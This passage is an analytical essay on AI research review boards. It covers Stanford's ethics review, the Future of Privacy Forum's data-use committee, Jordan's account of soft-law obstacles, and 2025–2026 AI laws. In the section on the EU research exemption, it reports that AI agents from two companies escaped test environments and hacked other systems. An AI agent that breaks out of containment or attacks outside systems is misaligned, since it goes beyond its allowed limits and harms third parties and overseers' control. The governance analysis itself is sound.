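Stanford University soon tried a different approach, the Ethics and Society Review, because IRBs usually decline to review AI projects that have no human subjects, even if the results could harm society. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) reported on their own board's first year in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, and cited Jordan's paper as one of the calls for regulated review.

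Researchers who apply to a large AI funding programme at Stanford include a short statement of the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. The programme first judges the proposals on merit. A panel then reads those recommended for funding and sends the researchers comments, which may lead to several rounds of discussion. Panellists have come from fields including computer science, medicine, philosophy, anthropology and history. The programme releases the money only when this process is complete. Rejection at this stage is possible but rare.

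The board reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. All the large projects and 29% of the smaller "seed" grants went through at least one round of comments. In a survey, 58% of the researchers said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. These answers are encouraging, but they came from people who had just received grants and may want more. The survey also measured changes to research plans, which may or may not prevent harm.

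Stanford's panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the inclusion of diverse stakeholders, dual use and representation in data. Only dual use has an explicit place in Jordan's design. Bernstein and colleagues gave the example of software meant to keep students from dropping out, which might learn to focus on those who are easiest to retain and neglect those most at risk. Under Jordan's groups, a committee would ask whether students might come to depend on the software, but it could easily miss the students the software neglects. However, Stanford's board covers only projects seeking funding from one programme. An AIRC would also review work with other funding, and researchers would know in advance what to expect because its levels are fixed.

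Companies and hospitals have set up their own boards, mostly to review software they intend to use. Between July and September 2023, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science, and published the results in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024). Eight reported a review board: four in health, two in finance, one in technology and one in government. None of the 17 thought an IRB was sufficient, partly because IRBs cover only research and few companies know them well. That supports Jordan's case for a separate committee, though the sample was small and the researchers had looked for people likely to be involved in responsible AI work.

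Three of the eight boards, including both in finance, matched the intensity of review to the risk, as Jordan had proposed. Banks already had officers who checked financial models. The boards differed most in their power. Three could only advise, while the others decided by majority, unanimity, consensus or the ruling of their co-chairs. Hadley and colleagues also found that the boards knew little about how well they worked. Some counted approvals or the problems they caught before release, and several had no measure. One finance board judged itself by the absence of public failures, which could reflect luck rather than careful review.

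## The Future of Privacy Forum and the question of who could enforce review

Stanford attached its review to a funding programme. The Future of Privacy Forum, Jordan's next employer, tried to set up a board to review another kind of project, in which academics study data that companies already hold.

### A review board for company data

The Forum began this work before it published Jordan's design. In *A push for meaningful corporate data research ethics reviews is underway*, Kaye reported in 2019 that the Forum had just started a two-year project on ethics review for companies. It didn't yet know whether the reviewers should be a board, a community group or outside experts. Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave the Forum a grant. According to the Forum's *FPF Receives Grant To Design Ethical Review Process for Research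 Access*, the grant would fund a pool of independent experts to vet joint projects between companies and academics.

Much research on company data never reaches an IRB, because the company collected the data earlier for its own purposes, no federal agency funds the project, or the data are already public. In January 2012, for example, Facebook changed the news feeds of about 689,000 users to test whether cheerful or gloomy posts affected what those users wrote. Researchers at Cornell University worked on the study, but Cornell's IRB decided that it fell outside the university's review programme because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. The public learned of the experiment when the results came out in 2014.

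The grant announcement described Jordan's AI committee as one possible model for the new board. Her first title at the Forum was policy counsel, and the Forum's *FPF Welcomes New Staff to Focus on Artificial Intelligence and Mobility* described her job as leading the review project. According to her CV, she was promoted to senior researcher in January 2021.

In the first half of 2021 the Forum was preparing to launch the board as the Ethical Data Use Committee. The Forum's *Supporting Responsible Research and Data Protection* explained that the committee would review projects before they began if they used data not gathered for research, and would recommend ways to improve their privacy, security and ethics. The launch announcement, *FPF Ethical Data Use Committee will Support Research*, offered companies and their research partners "ethics review as a service". Members would include academics,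 ethicists, technologists and lawyers. They would receive training in data protection, AI and applied ethics, serve for a term and consult technical specialists when a project required it.

Suppose a company that makes fitness trackers wants to give heart-rate records to a university team studying early signs of infection. The Forum's committee might advise the company to remove location data and the team to check whether its model works equally well for people of different ages, but neither would have to comply. The committee in Jordan's 2019 design could stop a project, while the Forum's could only advise clients who chose to consult it. The Forum had already said in its grant announcement that an IRB's final, unappealable decisions would be hard to reproduce in a company.

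In *Beyond IRBs*, from an earlier Forum project on the same problem, Garfinkel (2017) had warned more bluntly that self-regulation rarely protects the weaker side when one party has much more power. Garfinkel argued that the failure of self-regulation in the 1950s and 1960s had led to the Belmont Report and the Common Rule. An outside committee is more independent than a company's own staff, but the people whose data is used don't choose the committee, and a company that expects an unfavorable review can decide not to request one.

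When the Forum announced the launch, it was still looking for partners for a last round of pilot tests. Participation was confidential, and free for those who gave feedback. No review by the committee, list of its members or notice of its closure appears to be public. The committee may have reviewed pilot projects in confidence, but outsiders can't judge whether it worked.

### Other work at the Forum, and her departure

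Jordan also wrote for the Forum about how companies share data with researchers. Her staff page lists *Data Sharing … By Any Other Name* and *Overcoming Hurdles to Effective Data Sharing for Researchers*. The second apparently dates from January 2022. The Forum held four online dinner discussions on the subject in late 2021, according to its *2021 Annual Report* (2022). It later published a *Playbook* of best practices for this kind of data sharing, which its *2022 Annual Report* (2023) describes as a guide for companies and research institutions.

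Her other work there included writing on AI in the COVID-19 pandemic and *The Spectrum of AI*, a companion to an infographic about the range of techniques called AI. That range matters for review because a board responsible for "AI" has to know whether the term includes ordinary statistics.

The staff page now describes Jordan in the past tense, but there seems to be no reliable public record of when she left or of any later post. Several other people share her name, so a search result for a Sara Jordan who works in technology or ethics may be about someone else.

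### Three obstacles to AI review boards

Jordan's 2019 paper had described what an AI review board should do. In *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence Review in a Soft Law Environment* (2021), she asked who could enforce a board's decisions, a problem the Forum's committee faced in practice. She observed that few institutions that publish AI principles both propose review boards and describe how they would operate. The IEEE's guidance on ethical design recommended boards of impartial experts who would follow a project from its start, but it left the industry to develop the boards' standards.

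Soft law consists of standards, codes and commitments that shape conduct but that no state directly enforces. A researcher who breaks a professional code may lose reputation or the chance to publish, but no court will impose a fine. Jordan drew on the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who argue that hard and soft law differ by degree. Law is harder when its rules are precise, its obligations are firm and a third party can interpret and apply it. A company's pledge to develop AI "responsibly" is soft in all three respects. A statute is hard in all three if it requires a named authority to approve each experiment, fines anyone who skips that step and lets a tribunal hear appeals.

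Research on human subjects combines the two kinds. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki calls for committees to review medical research, but it isn't a treaty. In the United States the Common Rule adds legal force, and some journals add pressure. Jordan pointed out that misconduct still occurs despite these controls. One of her examples was Diederik Stapel, a Dutch psychologist who became prominent partly through data he had invented. AI boards would lack legal force like the Common Rule's. Public shock at experiments like those of the Nazi doctors had led to earlier boards, but no AI experiment had caused a similar reaction.

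Jordan named authority as the first obstacle. An organisation without legal backing may keep reorganising itself as demands change, because nothing holds it to its original rules. In an extreme case in 2019, Google announced an AI ethics board and, as Kaye reported, shut it down about a week later after employees objected to one of its members. Such an organisation must also compete with others that have issued their own principles. Jordan quoted the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls, who feared a "market for principles" in which companies would choose whichever code suited them. Finally, the organisation's remit may grow without limit, a complaint researchers had long made about IRBs.

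Competition between codes may matter less than she suggested, since she also reported that the main sets of AI principles largely agree. When two codes both require fairness, a company gains much more if nobody checks whether it follows either than it does by choosing between them.

The second obstacle was scope. A board for AI research might need computer scientists, specialists in the field of application, cybersecurity staff and the people who run computing clusters. A board for AI products might need data engineers, app developers and marketing staff. These professions have different codes of ethics, and no single body licenses them the way medical boards license doctors. Governments also disagreed about what AI was. Jordan wrote that any board would sit uncomfortably "between Silicon Valley, Brussels, and Singapore", and she expected that a state body would eventually settle the definition.

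Jordan concluded that the professions with a stake in AI review formed an unmanageably large group. This is a serious problem for anyone writing standards for the whole field, but less so for a local board. Her own 2019 design had seven members. A hospital's IRB doesn't have a member from every branch of medicine, and it can invite an outside expert when it needs one.

The third obstacle, risk assessment, concerns timing. Existing boards assume they can control the risks of research by setting conditions before it starts. But researchers may wrong people when they build a dataset, before they test any algorithm on it. Kaye described how the photo app Ever had used its customers' pictures to train a facial-recognition system. A board that examined only the finished system's accuracy would have been too late to help customers who objected to the use of their photos. The Ethical Data Use Committee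 would have had a similar problem, because it would have reviewed projects after companies had already collected the data.

Jordan still proposed adapting the biosafety committees. A board can use that model to sort projects by risk, but not to determine when a project begins.

### Who might run the boards

Jordan thought a consortium or trust would probably have to coordinate AI review, since no single profession or organisation could dominate it. Her main precedent was the Forest Stewardship Council, a non-profit founded in 1993 after governments failed to agree on a forest treaty. It sets standards for managing forests, and independent certifiers check whether forest owners meet them. Jordan attributed its success to its relationship with the World Wildlife Fund and its reputation for independence.

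Demand also mattered, because retailers wanted timber with a label that customers trusted. AI research has no equivalent label, although a funder or journal could refuse projects that lacked a certificate. The forest scheme also shows how principles multiply, since timber producers soon backed rival labels.

For AI, Jordan named four organisations that might become the main authority if powerful states supported them: the IEEE, the computing society ACM, the Partnership on AI and the Future of Life Institute. She added that the Future of Privacy Forum might grow into the role from its existing expertise, or that large consulting firms might set up boards for particular industries. Jordan worked for the Forum and volunteered in the IEEE, whose magazine published the article. She wrote that the organisation would need a lot of money, partners unused to working together and a willingness to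 protect early adopters' reputations if the system failed.

She concluded that it was hard to see where AI review boards could come from if soft law alone governed them, mainly because nobody had a clear reason to take the first risk. The Forum had taken part of that risk, with a foundation's money, and was looking for companies willing to join.

The article appeared in a special issue on soft law and AI. Its guest editors, Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021), responded by asking how much more scrutiny a technology needs when companies release it to millions of people, if academics must go through IRBs. They wanted some form of approval beyond companies' internal controls, but didn't specify one. They were generally more hopeful about soft law than Jordan was, but accepted that it couldn't solve every problem and should sometimes work alongside regulation.

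The articles came from a project that the Charles Koch Foundation funded and Arizona State University administered. The funding is unlikely to explain Jordan's conclusion, which goes against the preference for voluntary schemes that readers might suspect. The foundation belongs to a philanthropic network that has long favoured limited government.

### What the laws of 2025 and 2026 require

Governments have since passed laws on the most advanced AI, but these laws mostly regulate companies' general conduct and the models they release. *New York RAISE Act* (the news site The Paypers, November 2026) compares the New York and California laws. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the first state law to require independent audits. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026)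 sets out the European Commission's new powers.

| Law | Main requirements or powers | Must anyone approve research in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | No |
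| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act, with enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Only for some tests outside the laboratory |

A published framework differs from a review board because the developer writes its own rules. Under SB 53, California can penalise a large developer that breaks its published framework, but no official or committee has to approve the developer's next experiment. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Illinois's auditors will be outsiders, but an annual audit can't replace a decision made before a project begins.

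As Jordan expected, states have settled the question of scope through legislation. California based the scope of SB 53 on computing power and revenue, so it did not have to decide which techniques deserve review. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year. It therefore places no duties on a university team that trains a small model for a sensitive purpose, such as guessing people's religion from photographs, even though Jordan designed her committees for institutions like that team's.

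The EU's rules on testing in real-world conditions come closest to her 2019 committee. A company that wants to test software for ranking job applicants on real applicants before selling it must send a plan to a national authority for approval and generally obtain the participants' informed consent. The law requires this review before each test begins, but only for systems that the Act lists as high-risk. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved unless national law provides otherwise.

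Congress has considered going further. Kaye described a 2019 Senate bill, the DETOUR Act, that would have required platforms with at least 100 million users to set up an IRB with the power to reject behavioural research on their users. It did not become law. The AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Ed Markey reintroduced in December 2025, would require a review of risks before companies deploy AI in areas such as employment and housing. It has also stalled, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology*.

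Jordan's pessimism about soft law has held up reasonably well, since no voluntary body has become a general authority on AI review. But these laws weaken the idea that only state authority was missing, because states now have considerable power over AI developers and have used it mainly to require disclosure.

### The EU's research exemption

A 2026 dispute in Europe concerned when regulation should begin. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. The Next Web (October 2026) reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* that some lawyers argued the AI Act did not apply to such tests because of its research exemption. Reuters (December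 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model or system goes on the market or into service. A company can therefore argue that an unreleased model was still in testing when its agent escaped. The argument is much weaker if the model was already on sale.

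The same article says the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that hacks another organisation's computers has affected the real world, but the companies could reply that they had planned a contained test and never meant to run one outside. The Commission could instead point to the duties of companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models, which include assessing and reducing serious risks from a model's development as well as its use.

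If the companies' reading prevails, a developer needs permission to deliberately test a high-risk system on the public, but the Act may not cover a developer whose supposedly contained test goes wrong. Other laws, such as those against hacking, could still apply, but only after the damage, whereas Jordan's 2019 design would have required review before the test.

### Where voluntary arrangements have worked

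The main argument for soft law is speed. As the Federation of American Scientists notes, AI can change so fast that a bill is out of date before it leaves committee, and agencies may lack the expertise to regulate it. For example, the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in 2021, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. Marchant and Gutierrez's *Soft Law 2.0* (2023) presents soft law as an agile and effective way to govern AI.

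Voluntary practice, a form of soft law, also gave legislators something to build on. Anthropic published a safety framework in 2023, and sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in 2024. In 2025 California made such frameworks compulsory and enforceable for the largest developers.

Some voluntary schemes have changed behaviour without a new law. In 2005 leading medical journals began refusing to publish clinical trials that researchers hadn't registered in advance. The number of trials on the main US register rose from about 13,000 in May to nearly 23,000 in October. Stanford's AI review also works without a statute, because it controls grants. These examples count against Jordan's conclusion if it means that soft law can't produce any effective review, but they fit a narrower version, that a board needs control over something researchers want, such as money or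 publication.

Companies that pay for their own research are harder to influence in this way. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018 and, as Kaye reported, published the board's membership and operating principles. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. Three years later a majority of the board voted against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. Axon's chief executive announced plans for the drones anyway, as a defence against school shootings. Nine board members resigned, and the company paused the project.
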